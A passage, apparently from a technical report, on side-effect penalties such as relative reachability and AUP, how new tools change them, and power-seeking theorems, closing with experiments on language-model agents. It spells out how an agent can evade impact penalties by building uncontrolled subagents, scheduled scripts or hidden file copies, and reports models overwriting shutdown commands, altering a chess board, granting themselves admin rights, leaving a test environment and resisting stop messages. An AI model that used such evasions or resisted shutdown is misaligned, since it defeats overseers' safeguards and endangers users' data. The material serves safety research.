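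A robot can save time by kicking a bucket of water into a swimming pool. That water can never be recovered, but people wouldn't want it back. If the bucket held a carefully measured mixture of chemicals, the same kick might destroy a week of someone's work. The two kicks are almost identical physically and equally irreversible, so distinguishing them seems to require even more knowledge of what people want than the previous example did.

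Krakovna replies that a penalty can take these differences into account in two ways. If the robot's task is urgent, such as putting out a fire on the far side of the pool, the designer can lower the weight of the whole penalty. If the contents of the bucket are valuable, the designer can give more weight to states in which they are intact. She accepts that this brings human values into the penalty, but argues that a penalty is still worthwhile if it requires less information about human preferences than teaching an agent all of them would. Some of that information might come from the starting state, since people have usually arranged their surroundings to suit themselves, and some could come from human feedback.

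Accepting this reply means giving up on a value-free penalty, and the remaining disagreement is about how much information is enough. Naiff and Goel are somewhat optimistic. They argue that people who disagree about whether an invasion is good can still agree that it is a big change. Where people disagree about that too, a designer can treat an action as high-impact if anyone considers it so, because mistakes in this direction make the agent less useful but not more dangerous. But the bucket example shows that people need quite specific facts to judge some small changes, and an agent with many tools makes many small changes.

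Designers can also ask people about individual cases instead of settling everything in advance. Arbital suggests using a penalty to show operators a plan's largest effects, and Lindner and colleagues suggest having the agent ask for feedback when the penalty is high. Someone then decides whether the pruned backup matters. This only works if the penalty is large enough to be noticed, so it needs suitable variables, but designers don't have to specify fully how much each one matters.

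For the same reason, weights cannot make up for a poor representation. In the file example, giving the state (1, 1) a weight of ½ instead of ¼ doubles the penalty for pruning, from 0.25 to 0.5. No weights on F = 1 and F = 0 can do this, because pruning doesn't change F. The designer therefore has to get the variables right before asking people how much each state is worth. Even a good list of variables can become outdated. Arbital warns that a list of dangerous variables is vulnerable if the AI gains the ability to affect new things.

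## Recomputing the penalty when the agent gains a tool

A new tool changes the penalty for acts that the agent could already perform, even if the penalty's variables are still the right ones. Relative reachability compares the agent's options after acting with its options after doing nothing, and a new tool can add to either set. The penalty for a destructive act goes up if the tool adds options that the act would remove, and goes down if the tool lets the agent undo the damage.

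### Penalties for old acts

Both effects appear in the file example. The table shows the agent's penalty for deleting both copies under tool sets 1 and 2, with γ = 0.9 and no disk failures.

| Target state (P, B) | Reachability after doing nothing, tool set 1 | Reachability after doing nothing, tool set 2 | Reachability after deleting both, either set |
|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 1) | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| (1, 0) | 0 | 0.9 | 0 |
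| (0, 1) | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| (0, 0) | 0.9 | 0.9 | 1 |

Under tool set 1, the agent loses access only to (1, 1), so the penalty is 1/4 = 0.25. Under tool set 2, it also loses access to (1, 0), which it could have reached in one step by pruning, so the penalty is (1 + 0.9)/4 = 0.475. The user loses the same two copies either way, but the penalty nearly doubles because the agent can no longer leave the file without a backup, an option the user may never have wanted it to have.

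By contrast, the copy tool lowers the penalty for pruning. Under tool set 2, the penalty is 0.25 because the agent can't return to (1, 1) after pruning. Under tool set 3, it can return in one step by copying the primary, so the reachability of (1, 1) rises from 0 to 0.9, the loss falls from 1 to 0.1, and the penalty falls to 0.1/4 = 0.025. The penalty for deleting both copies stays at 0.475 because there is no primary left to copy.

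AUP gives different results. Suppose again that its only auxiliary reward is 1 for each month the file opens, and that disks can fail. Doing nothing is worth 10 and deleting both copies is worth 0, so the penalty for deletion is 1 under every tool set. The pruning tool doesn't raise this penalty, since pruning never helps to keep a file. The copy tool lowers the penalty for pruning from about 0.53 to 0.1. After pruning, the file survives the month with probability 0.9, and if it does, the agent can make a new backup and keep the file forever. Pruning is therefore worth 0.9 × (1 + 0.9 × 10) = 9, which gives a penalty of (10 − 9)/10 = 0.1.

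### Whether the agent will undo the damage

Reachability is calculated as if the agent will follow its best policy, so the penalty of 0.025 for pruning the backup is based on the agent copying the primary at the next opportunity. An agent that never copies the primary gets the same penalty for pruning.

Even an agent that intends to copy the file may be too late, because the disk can fail in the month when the agent prunes. If the calculation includes disk failures, the reachability of (1, 1) after pruning is 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.81, and the penalty is 0.19/4, or about 0.048. This penalty reflects the 10% risk in the first month but not what the agent does afterwards. If the agent leaves the file without a backup for a year, the risk of losing it rises to about 72%.

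A stepwise baseline discourages the agent from restoring the backup. Once the backup is gone, the baseline for the next month is (1, 0). Copying the primary takes the agent to (1, 1), from which (1, 0) is one step away, so the agent incurs another penalty of 0.1/4 = 0.025. The total penalty is therefore 0.05 for pruning and then restoring the backup, but only 0.025 for pruning it and leaving it that way. AUP also penalizes the repair, because restoring the backup raises the attainable reward from 9 to 10 and AUP penalizes gains. Undiscounted relative reachability doesn't penalize the repair, but it doesn't penalize pruning either if the calculation leaves out disk failures.

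A safety check for language-model agents rests on a similar assumption. *POLAR* (Kang, Cho and colleagues, 2026) describes a gate that checks, before each tool call, whether the call could be undone. A person first lists which tools reverse which others, under what conditions and with what losses. The gate then searches this list for a sequence of tools that would undo the proposed call. Each step gets a score from 0 to 1, and the sequence gets the lowest of these scores. The gate blocks the call if the sequence scores below 0.8 or if no complete sequence exists.

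Whether the gate allows an old tool therefore depends on the agent's other tools. In the file example, the gate would block pruning under tool set 2 but could allow it under tool set 3, if the list gave copying as the way to reverse pruning while the primary exists. Kang and colleagues warn that such a recovery sequence is "not proof that recovery will succeed", and the gate does not make the agent carry it out.

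In simulated customer-service tasks with six models in three domains, average task reward rose with the gate in eight of the 18 combinations of model and domain. For one small model handling airline bookings, it rose from 0.351 to 0.462, but for a larger model handling retail orders, it fell from 0.455 to 0.213. The gate often blocked returns and exchanges, which customers may legitimately want. A version that accepted only exact inverses blocked nearly every change to an airline booking, and its gain of 0.087 was about the same as the full version's 0.080 in that test. The improvement may therefore come from refusing more calls rather than from finding ways to reverse them. The scores measure task success, so they don't show how much harm the gate prevented.

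### Granted and acquired tools

If a designer grants the agent a tool, the agent has that tool whether or not it acts. Both the actual state and the baseline include the tool, so there is no penalty for receiving it. If the agent acquires a tool by acting, only the actual state includes it. The coding agent in the Railway incident acquired a tool this way when it found an access token on the user's machine. A tool that a designer grants only because the agent asked for it also counts as acquired by acting, since asking is an act.

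Suppose an agent with tool set 2 starts at (1, 0), with no backup, and can spend a month obtaining a token that unlocks the copy tool. Without disk failures, (1, 1) is then one step away instead of two, so its reachability is 0.9 rather than 0.81. No state becomes harder to reach, so the relative reachability penalty is 0. But if the designer counts holding the token as part of the state and the agent can't give it up, the penalty is above 0, because the agent has lost access to every state in which it lacks the token.

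AUP penalizes the agent for acquiring the token because it counts gains, but the size of the penalty depends on whether the agent could have obtained the token later. With disk failures, taking the token now is worth 0.9 × (1 + 0.9 × 10) = 9.

- If the token will still be there next month, doing nothing now is worth 0.9 × (1 + 0.9 × 9) = 8.19. The penalty is (9 − 8.19)/8.19, or about 0.10.
- If this is the only chance to take the token, doing nothing is worth 4.74, the value of a file that never gets a backup. The penalty is (9 − 4.74)/4.74, or about 0.90.

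The difference arises because AUP treats abilities the agent could gain later as abilities it already partly has. Picking up a token that was always available therefore adds little to the penalty. This gives reviewers a reason to search the agent's surroundings for credentials before deployment rather than rely on the penalty.

### Building another agent

An agent that can build a second agent has gained an unusually large new action. Naiff and Goel review an argument by the AI safety researcher Stuart Armstrong that building a second agent can defeat penalties such as AUP. The penalty measures what the original agent can do, which can stay the same while the second agent acts.

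In a grid world that Armstrong described in 2020, a robot earns its reward when any robot steps on a blue button. A red button supplies the auxiliary reward used to compute the penalty. The robot starts eight steps from the red button, so the auxiliary reward it can attain is γ⁸. In one version, the penalty applies only to gains over a baseline in which the robot never acted, so the robot incurs a penalty whenever it is fewer than eight steps from the red button.

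The short route to the blue button passes too close to the red one, so the robot takes a 28-step detour if the penalty's weight is high. But it could use nearby parts to build a second robot, which could take the short route in nine steps. The second robot can pass close to the red button without any penalty, because the formula depends on how quickly the first robot could get the red button pressed. Building the second robot is the faster option if it takes fewer than 19 steps and doesn't itself incur a penalty.

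To avoid the penalty, the first robot must not be able to redirect the second. If it could order the second robot onto the red button, the first robot's attainable reward would rise as the second approached the button, and so would the penalty. A penalty on gains in attainable reward therefore gives an agent a reason to build something it doesn't control.

The stepwise baseline is weaker still:

1. The robot builds the second robot without disturbing its own route to the red button, so its attainable reward doesn't change.
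2. Before switching it on, the robot programs it to stay out of the way if the first robot heads for the red button, and otherwise to pursue the blue button by any means. AUP calculates what the first robot could earn if it did head for the red button, and in that case the second robot would not interfere. The attainable reward is still the same.
3. The first robot then does nothing forever. Its action is identical to the baseline action, so its penalty is zero whatever the second robot does.

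The second agent doesn't have to be intelligent. Suppose the file agent has tool set 2 and gains a tool for scheduling scripts. It writes a script that will prune the backup in a month unless the agent cancels it. The agent could still cancel the script and keep the file forever, so the attainable reward stays at 10 and AUP's penalty is 0. Pruning the backup directly would have given a penalty of 0.53. The agent then does nothing, and the script prunes the backup.

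Inaction rollouts would catch this script, because they simulate the months after pruning, when the attainable reward is lower. But the agent could instead write a script that first hides a copy of the file elsewhere and restores everything on the agent's command. Because the agent could give this command at any time, its attainable reward stays at 10 throughout the rollout. But the agent never gives the command, so the user loses the file when the disk fails.

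Penalties on losses are harder to evade. In another version of the grid world, the robot has to give its own legs to the second robot. It then can't reach the red button itself, so it incurs a penalty unless it can still give the second robot orders. *AGI Agent Safety by Iteratively Improving the Utility Function* (2020) similarly predicts that penalties that preserve an agent's abilities will favour subagents the agent can easily stop or redirect. Armstrong concludes that relative reachability largely survives the objection if its baseline is a world in which the agent never acted, but not if it uses a stepwise baseline.

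This is only limited reassurance, because relative reachability was not designed to prevent gains. Naiff and Goel point out that a powerful agent has so many available actions that it can do great damage and still keep its options open. They think a state-distance penalty would work better, since the state of the world is the same whichever agent changed it. But that penalty also needs a different baseline, because under the stepwise baseline the original agent can avoid later penalties by doing nothing.

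Another response is to restrict the creation of new agents. *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents* (Nayebi, 2025) includes "spawn" as an explicit action and makes the list of active subagents part of the state. Every new agent must inherit the original agent's safety objectives, which take priority over the task and include an extension of AUP to agents that are uncertain about the state of the world. If the agent learns these objectives accurately enough and plans well enough, the probability of a violation over a fixed number of steps has an upper bound.

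This would help if software creates agents only through a recognized command. The rule would not cover a script written with an ordinary file command or a boulder the agent sets rolling, which is one of Armstrong's examples. Nayebi also proves that no general procedure can decide whether an arbitrary altered agent will ever break the rules. The remaining problems Nayebi lists include long-running agents with tools and open-ended sets of actions.

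### Tying the penalty to the agent's own goal

Alexander Turner, first author on the paper that introduced AUP, proposed replacing the auxiliary rewards with the agent's own task reward, R. An agent usually gains power to pursue its goal more effectively, so he would penalize it for becoming more able to achieve that goal. A second agent could keep the penalty low only by preventing the original from becoming better at its task, which would seem to remove the reason for building the second agent.

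Let V(s) be the most discounted task reward that the agent could earn from state s. If the agent takes action a, the next state is s′, and if it does nothing, the next state is s″. In Turner's final version, the penalty is

λ · max(E[V(s′)] − E[V(s″)], 0) / (V(s) − Q(s, ∅)).

The numerator measures how much the action improves the agent's future prospects compared with doing nothing. It leaves out any reward earned immediately, so the agent isn't penalized for completing its task. The denominator is what the agent would give up by doing nothing for one step. Without this scaling, an agent that could already achieve almost everything would get only tiny penalties for further gains. In a small test with an off switch, the agent disabled the switch when λ was 1 or less under the earlier form of AUP, but only when λ was 0.125 or less under the new form.

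Armstrong replied that the agent can still time the construction to avoid the penalty. Suppose building the second agent takes N turns. The original programs it to hold both agents still for one turn if it is finished in N turns, and to start work at once if it is finished in N + 1. Work on the goal then begins at the same time either way, so building and pausing for a turn have the same value, and building incurs no penalty. Once the second agent is running, the original does nothing and incurs no further penalties.

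In Armstrong's view, the underlying problem is that an agent can change what the penalty measures by restricting its own future actions. For example, a robot that disabled its own ability to turn could pass the red button without becoming able to press it. Turner largely agreed and wondered whether some design would remove the agent's incentive to restrict itself.

They leave open how often a real agent could carry out such a plan. Armstrong shows that a suitable second agent can exist without adding to the penalty, but the first agent must also avoid the penalty at every step of building it. He considers this the part of his argument most open to criticism. He expects a very capable agent to manage it because nobody has proved it impossible, which is weak evidence about any particular agent. For simple scripts, though, the file example suggests that little capability is needed.

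Victoria Krakovna objected to Turner's proposal for a different reason. Her example was an AI that earns reward by designing viruses in a laboratory. Turner's penalty applies when the AI reads biology textbooks, because that makes it better at its task, but may not apply when it lets a virus escape and cause a pandemic, because that doesn't help it design more viruses. The same problem arises for the file agent if its task is answering emails, because pruning the backup doesn't make it better at that.

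Turner accepted that the proposal did not suit ordinary side effects. He intended it for highly capable agents, which he thought would do most of their damage by seeking power. Krakovna was not convinced, since an accident can be catastrophic without anyone taking control. Rohin Shah, another AI safety researcher, questioned whether an agent can pursue a goal over time without becoming more able to achieve it. It is unclear, for instance, whether a factory manager who must not increase production capacity may repair a broken machine. For an agent that handles files, Krakovna's objection is enough to rule out using Turner's version as the only penalty.

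### Resetting the weight

A new tool also changes the effect of a given penalty weight. Suppose β is 40 in the file example. Under tool set 2, the agent prunes only if the freed storage is worth more than 0.25 × 40 = 10 points, but under tool set 3 it prunes if the storage is worth more than 0.025 × 40 = 1 point. If a lost file is again a loss of 100 points, a month without a backup loses 10 points on average, so the 10-point threshold was about right and the 1-point threshold is far too low.

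Raising β to 400 returns the threshold for pruning to 10 points. But it also raises the penalty for deleting both copies from 19 points to 190, so the agent may refuse to delete a file that the user wants gone. No single value of β restores both penalties. The designer would have to adjust the weights of individual states or penalize the time that the file spends without a backup.

New variables cause a similar problem for state-distance penalties. If a designer adds disk usage in gigabytes to a penalty that already includes B, using one extra gigabyte counts as much as losing the backup. *Focused Skill Discovery* (2025) divides each variable's weight by the largest possible change in that variable. If disk usage ranges from 0 to 1,000, one gigabyte counts a thousandth as much as the backup. This makes the units comparable, but filling an empty disk now counts as much as losing the backup,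 and the designer needs to know the user's priorities to judge whether it should.

Designers can also set the weight by trial. Krakovna and colleagues tried eight values of β from 0.1 to 300 in each of their small worlds and kept the one that gave the best results. They could do this because each world had a hidden score for what the designer really wanted. Overman and Bayati instead adjust the weight while the agent is working:

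λₜ₊₁ = λₜ + η(ℓₜ − α).

Here ℓₜ is the harm observed at step t (from 0 to 1), α is the acceptable average, and η sets how large the adjustments are. With α = 0.05 and η = 1, one complete failure raises λ by 0.95, and 19 harmless steps bring it back down. If a high enough λ always makes the agent choose a safe default, the long-run average harm will not exceed α, even if circumstances change. In tests on coding tasks and text-based games, the observed rates closely matched the targets.

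The rule would respond to a new tool without anyone recalculating the penalty, but only after someone had observed harm. A missing backup causes no visible harm until the disk fails, so λ would keep falling until then. An average is also a poor target when the first failure is permanent.

### A checklist for each new tool

1. **Revisit the variables.** Repeat the exact test with the enlarged action set, including combinations of the new tool with old ones. A scheduling tool, for example, requires a variable for the scripts that are waiting to run. If the tool can start other agents or processes, include their actions too.

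2. **Retrain or extend the encoder.** Check whether the representation shows that the agent has used the tool, and retrain on data that includes it if not. Then recompute the penalties for a fixed list of old acts, because retraining can change them as well. Naiff and Goel warn that a measure of impact may drift away from what people mean by it as the agent's world model changes, and found little research on this. Test the agent's own caution separately. *Small agents should know what their tools do* (2026) reports that models trained without descriptions of tools' effects tied the habit of asking for confirmation to tool names, and lost much of it with unfamiliar tools.

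3. **Recompute the baseline.** For a granted tool, use the new action set on both sides of the comparison. If the baseline still used tool set 1 after the agent gained the pruning tool, the penalty for deleting both copies would stay at 0.25 instead of rising to 0.475. For a tool the agent acquired by acting, the baseline must start from the state before the acquisition. Check too that doing nothing is still safe, since a script may keep running while the agent is idle.

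4. **Rescale the penalty weight.** List the old acts with their penalties before and after the change, and convert each into the reward at which the agent would go ahead. Look first at acts whose penalty has fallen because the new tool can reverse them. Before accepting the lower figure, run the agent in a simulator and count how often it reverses them in time.

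## Judging whether new actions strengthen the incentive to gain power

Many AI safety researchers expect agents with very different goals to seek power, because power helps with almost any goal. This idea is called instrumental convergence. A new tool gives an agent power, but it can strengthen the agent's incentive to seek power, weaken it or leave it unchanged, depending on which states the tool makes available. In small environments, several theorems make it possible to check which effect a tool has.

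### Defining power

Turner, Smith and colleagues (2019), in *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power*, define power as the ability to achieve a range of goals. Draw a reward function R at random from some distribution, and let V(s) be the most discounted reward under R that the agent could earn starting from state s. The power of s is

((1 − γ) / γ) · E[V(s) − R(s)],

where E is the average over reward functions. Subtracting R(s) leaves out the reward for the current state, which the agent can no longer influence. The factor in front converts the total into an average reward per step, so that it stays finite as γ approaches 1. If an agent can never leave its current state, its power is that state's average reward.

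An action is more power-seeking than another if it leads to states with more power. The definition does not refer to other people. A robot that charges its battery seeks power in this sense, and so does one that disables its off switch.

### What "most reward functions" means

The theorems concern what is best under most reward functions, where "most" is counted over the ways of assigning the same rewards to different states. Suppose the file agent has tool set 2 and the disk never fails. The agent can stay permanently in (1, 1), (1, 0) or (0, 0). Three different rewards, such as 10, 5 and 0, can be assigned to these states in six ways. The agent does best by going to whichever state has the 10, and in four of the six assignments the primary copy still exists in that state.

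Turner and colleagues compare this to a vote. Each way of assigning a given set of rewards to states gets one vote, however unlikely a designer would be to choose it. A claim holds for most reward functions if, whatever rewards one starts with, there are at least as many votes for it as against it.

The theorems also require a symmetry in the environment. Call the patterns of future visits that the agent's policies can produce from a state its options there. The options at s contain a copy of the options at s′ if swapping some pairs of states turns every option at s′ into an option at s. Turner and colleagues prove three main results:

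- If the options at s contain a copy of those at s′, at least as many reassignments give s more power as give s′ more power.
- If the options after action a contain a copy of those after a′, at least as many reassignments favour a as favour a′. This holds only if the agent can't reach the states on either branch except by choosing that branch now.
- If the agent cares only about its long-run average reward, what matters is where it could end up. Suppose one set of long-run outcomes contains a copy of another, and neither set shares states with any remaining outcome. Then at least as many reassignments favour ending up in the larger set.

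The file agent doesn't meet the condition on actions, because it can reach (0, 0) by deleting both copies now or by waiting and deleting them later. But the result about long-run outcomes applies. The two states in which the primary exists contain a copy of the single state in which it doesn't, so most reward functions favour keeping the primary. Under tool set 1, there is one state of each kind, so reward functions are evenly split between keeping the primary and deleting it.

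Models of AI systems often represent shutdown as one state that the agent can't leave. If the agent could settle in at least two other states, most reward functions favour avoiding shutdown. In the video game Pac-Man, for example, a player who dies immediately reaches a single final state, while a player who survives can still reach thousands.

### The file agent's power

Suppose each state's reward is drawn independently from the uniform distribution between 0 and 1. An agent that can settle in any of n states one step away then has power n/(n + 1), the average value of the largest of n such draws.

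| Tool set | Power at the start | Power after pruning | Power after deleting both | Share of reward functions for which it is best not to delete both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2/3 | Not available | 1/2 | 1/2 |
| 2 | 3/4 | 2/3 | 1/2 | 2/3 |
| 3 | 3/4 | 3/4 | 1/2 | 2/3 |

The pruning tool raises the agent's power and gives it more reason to keep the primary copy, but it makes the backup less safe. Under tool set 1, half of the reward functions favour leaving both copies alone. Under tool set 2, only a third do, because another third now favour pruning. An agent can therefore avoid deletion more often and still do more damage, as it does here.

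If the disk will eventually fail, an agent can't stay in (1, 0) forever. For a discount near 1, the pruning tool then adds almost nothing to the agent's power, which returns to about 2/3. Half of the reward functions again favour ending up without the file.

These shares describe what the environment favours before anyone has chosen a goal or trained an agent, so they are not forecasts of how agents will behave. If they were, the figure for tool set 1 would mean that half of all file agents delete the files in their care.

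### Agents that do not optimize

Trained agents rarely find the best policy, but *Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power* (Turner and Tadepalli, 2022) shows that they can tend to seek power without finding it. The result depends on whether changing a setting, such as the reward function, can redirect the agent. Suppose that whenever a setting makes the agent choose from a set of outcomes A, there are n ways to rearrange the setting so that it chooses from another set B instead, and that all the rearranged settings are different. Then at least n times as many rearrangements lead to B as to A. The result covers a procedure that tries several actions many times and then repeats the one that gave the best rewards, but not a procedure that always takes the same action, because it can't be redirected.

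Ability matters because an agent can be redirected only to outcomes it can find. In the video game Montezuma's Revenge, the learning method DQN never got out of the first room, so no choice of reward could have trained it to collect a sword elsewhere. Methods that explore better can learn to get the sword if it is worth more than the key in the first room. Turner and Tadepalli speculate that better training methods will generally be easier to redirect, and that sufficiently advanced ones will tend to produce agents that seek power.

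They also separate choosing among actions from choosing among outcomes. Suppose four of the five actions at the start of the game lead to death and only climbing down the ladder is safe. A procedure that rates the actions will pick one of the four deadly ones under most settings. If it rates the outcomes instead, it will pick the ladder under most settings, because far more outcomes can be reached by climbing down.

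The same distinction applies to tools. Suppose an engineer adds nine commands to tool set 1, all of which delete both copies. An agent that picks a command at random now deletes the file 10/11 of the time instead of half the time, but an agent that chooses by outcome has the same outcomes to choose from as before.

Krakovna and Kramar (2023), in *Power-seeking can be probable and predictive for trained agents*, assume that an agent learns a goal at random from all the reward functions that fit its behaviour in training. In the game CoinRun, for instance, the coin is always at the end of the level during training, so "reach the coin" and "reach the end" both fit. The agent then meets a new situation in which it can shut down or carry on, and from which it can't return to any state it saw in training. Rewards in the new states didn't affect training, so a goal still fits however those rewards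 are reassigned. If the agent can reach n states that it can keep revisiting, at least n/(n + 1) of the fitting goals favour avoiding shutdown. This result also assumes a high discount factor and no negative rewards.

A new tool can likewise lead to states that training never covered. Suppose training with tool set 1 has taught the file agent to keep the file, so that any goal it has learned must value (1, 1) above (0, 0). This training does not constrain the value of (1, 0). If the agent then gets the pruning tool, and the rewards are otherwise uniform and independent, a third of the goals that fit its training favour pruning and none favour deleting both copies. The theorem doesn't strictly apply, because the agent can still reach states from its training, but the example shows that random goals are most plausible in the states that only the new tool can reach.

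### Where the new options lie

Adding an action can't reduce an agent's attainable utility under any reward function, because the agent can still follow its old policy. Its power at each existing state therefore can't fall, but the agent doesn't necessarily have more reason to secure any particular state.

The table adds one invented tool at a time to tool set 2, again without disk failures and with a discount near 1.

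| Added tool | Power at the start | Power after deleting both | Share for which keeping the primary is best |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 3/4 | 1/2 | 2/3 |
| Switch a status light on or off, in any state | 6/7 | 2/3 | 2/3 |
| Seal both copies permanently, in either of two formats | 5/6 | 1/2 | 4/5 |
| After deleting both, put the space to either of two permanent uses | 5/6 | 3/4 | 2/5 |

The status light doubles the number of states everywhere. This gives the agent more power but doesn't change the share of reward functions that favour keeping the file, and deleting the file now reduces the agent's power by less than before. The other two tools raise the agent's starting power by the same amount but have opposite effects on the incentive, because one adds outcomes that require the file and the other adds outcomes that require deleting it. A reviewer couldn't distinguish these two tools by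 counting tools or calculating the agent's starting power.

A tool that reverses an action reduces how much power an agent can gain or lose by taking that action. Turner and colleagues prove that if an agent can move with certainty from either of two states to the other in one step, the power of the two states differs by at most 1 − γ for rewards between 0 and 1. For the same reason, an agent would lose little power by being shut down if it were sure to be running again one step later.

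Gaining power isn't always the best way to achieve a goal. In one of Turner and colleagues' examples, going north leads to a state with power 3/4, and going north-east leads to a state with power 2/3. The northern state gives access to all the other state's long-run outcomes and one more. But for two-thirds of reward functions, that extra outcome isn't the best one, and going north is a detour. AUP restrains gains in power whether or not the agent has a reason to seek them. To find out whether the agent has a reason, a reviewer must also ask which goals the extra options would serve.

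An agent also has to know that an option exists. By the original definition of power, anyone who can buy a lottery ticket has the power to win, since some policy picks the winning numbers. Turner and colleagues therefore define a second version, which uses the best policy the agent knows instead of the best possible one. If the file agent has never learned what pruning does, its power under tool set 2 is 3/4 by the original definition but 2/3 by the second. Explaining the tool to the agent would raise the second figure without adding any action.

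### What an agent can ensure and observe

Scott Garrabrant's theory of Cartesian frames describes an agent's options without using rewards. A Cartesian frame is a table in which each row is something the agent could choose, each column is a way the environment could be, and each cell is the resulting world. The agent can ensure a fact if some row makes it true in every column. The agent controls the fact if another row also makes the fact false in every column.

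Suppose the disk sometimes gives a warning, and the agent can see whether it does before deciding whether to delete both copies. The agent also gains a pruning tool, which it must schedule before it can see any warning.

| Choice | State if there is a warning | State if there is no warning |
|---|---|---|
| Do nothing | (1, 1) | (1, 1) |
| Delete both | (0, 0) | (0, 0) |
| Delete both only after a warning | (0, 0) | (1, 1) |
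| Delete both only without a warning | (1, 1) | (0, 0) |
| Schedule pruning in advance | (1, 0) | (1, 0) |

After a row is added, the agent can still ensure everything it could before. Here, the new row also lets it ensure that the primary exists without a backup.

Observation works differently, because adding a choice can take it away. An agent counts as observing the warning if, for any two of its choices, it also has a choice that matches the first when there is a warning and the second when there isn't. The first four rows pass this test, but adding the new row makes the agent fail it, because no row prunes only after a warning. The agent still sees the same screen, but it can no longer make all its choices depend on the warning. To do that, it would need nine rows, one for each way of assigning one of the three results to each of the two conditions.

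If the table records only F, scheduling the pruning looks the same as doing nothing. The agent then seems to observe the warning after all and to have gained no new control. A tool's apparent effect on an agent's abilities, like a side-effect penalty, therefore depends on the variables in the model. Cartesian frames also show only what the agent could do, so we can't use them to determine whether it has a reason to do it.

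### Whether the theorems apply to trained agents

Thorstad (2026), in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, separates the claim that power would help with many goals from the claim that agents will pursue it. Money would help most people, but few of them rob banks, because they also care about other things. The argument for catastrophic risk needs an even stronger claim, that agents will pursue power far enough to disempower humanity permanently. Thorstad notes that the theorems of Turner and colleagues don't establish this. An agent could seek power, as the theorems define it, to save the whales, and Turner and colleagues only conjecture that optimal policies tend to accumulate resources at others' expense.

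He also objects to counting states. He considers replacing the single shutdown state with Dreamland, a large network of harmless states that the agent can move around in but never leave. If Dreamland is big enough, the theorems imply that most reward functions favour entering it, so designers could remove the danger by building one. But if a capable agent would see Dreamland as no better than being shut down, the number of states is a poor guide to whether it will avoid shutdown.

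The file example has the same weakness. Suppose the agent deletes a file by overwriting the disk with one of eight patterns, and the model records which pattern it chose. The share of reward functions that favour keeping the primary under tool set 2 then falls from 2/3 to 2/10. If the model records only F, the share is 1/2 under every tool set. A designer could merge states that don't differ in any outcome that matters, as in the exact test for coarse models. The eight patterns would then count as one state, but somebody would have to decide which outcomes matter.

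Thorstad's most important objection is that an actual agent follows its own values, not rearrangements of them. Someone who helps an old woman across the street isn't lucky to have avoided robbing her, and giving that person the options of blackmail and murder doesn't make a crime more likely. Even imperfect training also selects for some values over others. Turner and colleagues accept that designers usually try to specify a good reward function, but reply that it may be hard to find one that doesn't favour harmful power-seeking.

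The disagreement is therefore about how far training determines an agent's preferences in new situations. Krakovna and Kramar's result applies if training leaves those preferences completely open. Thorstad thinks capable language models generalize from their training much better than that. As evidence, he reports that GPT-4o refused to consider giving everyone tumours to speed up cancer research. A stated refusal is some evidence about the model's values, but weaker evidence about what it would do with tools during a long task.

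Turner has since become more critical of his own theorems. In an early online exchange, the AI researcher Richard Ngo told him that optimal policies were the wrong thing to study, because the best policy in a realistic environment would be impossibly complex. Ngo added that the goals an agent learns may look nothing like a random reward function. Turner replied that an idealized model was a sensible first step, but later wrote that Ngo had been right and that ignoring the point had made his work much less useful. He now thinks the first paper also encouraged the mistake of treating reward as what a trained agent wants, when reward is a signal that reshapes the agent during training. He considers the paper with Tadepalli more relevant to real systems, and still thinks the theorems are informative about agents that plan towards internal goals.

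Philosophers have questioned how strong the tendency is even for random goals. According to Thorstad, Dmitri Gallow finds some bias towards keeping options open, but argues that disempowering people might close options by leaving the agent with fewer others to interact with. *The Veto Variable* (2026) tries to avoid the argument about random goals by deriving the direction of the incentive from assumptions about persistence, but leaves open the size of the effect. In *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, Tarsney (2025) concludes that there is some truth in instrumental convergence but that it may predict little, because options often can't be ranked by power without knowing the agent's goals. For example, one tool might open up two permanent outcomes and rule out two others, while another does the reverse. Tarsney thinks the idea is more predictive when an agent has a good chance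 of gaining near-absolute power. Few file tools provide that chance.

### Experiments with language model agents

Experiments usually test for something narrower than power in Turner's sense. *Lessons from a Chimp* (2025) explains that researchers tend to look for models that evade human control or win by illegitimate means. In one case, models playing chess against a strong program sometimes altered the board. In another, models solving maths problems sometimes overwrote a command to shut them down. *Questioning Instrumental Convergence in RLVR* (2026) instead scores models' written answers for this kind of reasoning at different points in training, which can reveal changes that a test of the finished model would miss.

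Song, Gore and Kleiman-Weiner (2025), in *Estimating the Empowerment of Language Model Agents*, measure how much an agent's actions reveal about later states:

average of I(a; s* | s),

where a is the action taken in state s, and s* is the state a random number of steps later. This measures the influence an agent exerts, not the options it has. A file agent that always does nothing scores zero under any tool set, and so does one that always prunes the backup, because knowing the action adds nothing if the agent never varies it.

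In one test, the agent had to find a username and password on a website and log in as an administrator. GPT-4o with a short memory succeeded in 137 of 182 attempts. Typing valid login details scored 0.268 bits on average, compared with −0.094 for invalid ones. (The estimates can be negative even though the true values can't.) The measure could therefore help a monitor notice when an agent gains access to something important, without needing a list of such moments in advance. This result isn't evidence that GPT-4o seeks power, since the task required it to log in.

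Song and colleagues also conclude that a high score need not mean useful control. In a customer-service test, smaller models made up invalid tool calls, and the variety of error messages they got back raised their scores. On another task, one model left the test environment for real websites in 40% of its attempts.

*SysAdmin* (Azarm, Wei and Nambiar, 2026) provides the most direct evidence on agents like today's. It had seven models administer a Linux computer and counted a model as seeking power if it acquired resources, evaded oversight or resisted termination beyond what the task required. For example, a model might create a user account as asked but also give itself administrator rights. An AI judge flagged 51 of 2,800 tasks, and human reviewers agreed on 40 of them. The table also shows how strongly each model resisted a message telling it to abandon its work.

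| Model | Corrected rate of power-seeking | Resistance to the stop message (0 to 1) |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 5.56% | 0.029 |
| GPT-5.2 | 1.54% | 0.340 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 1.03% | 0.713 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.78% | 0 |
| Grok 4 | 0.78% | 0.295 |
| GPT-5 mini | 0.28% | 0.028 |
| Grok 4 Fast | 0% | 0 |

Some of the highest figure reflects confusion, because Gemini 2.5 Pro could see the names of upcoming tasks and sometimes started on them without being asked, guessing at what they involved. A threat of termination did not raise the overall rate before correction, which was 1% with only the threat and 2% with no added pressure. The rate was 8.7% for tasks that took 16 to 20 turns, compared with 1% for those that took five or fewer, and the relationship held when Azarm and colleagues compared attempts at the same task.

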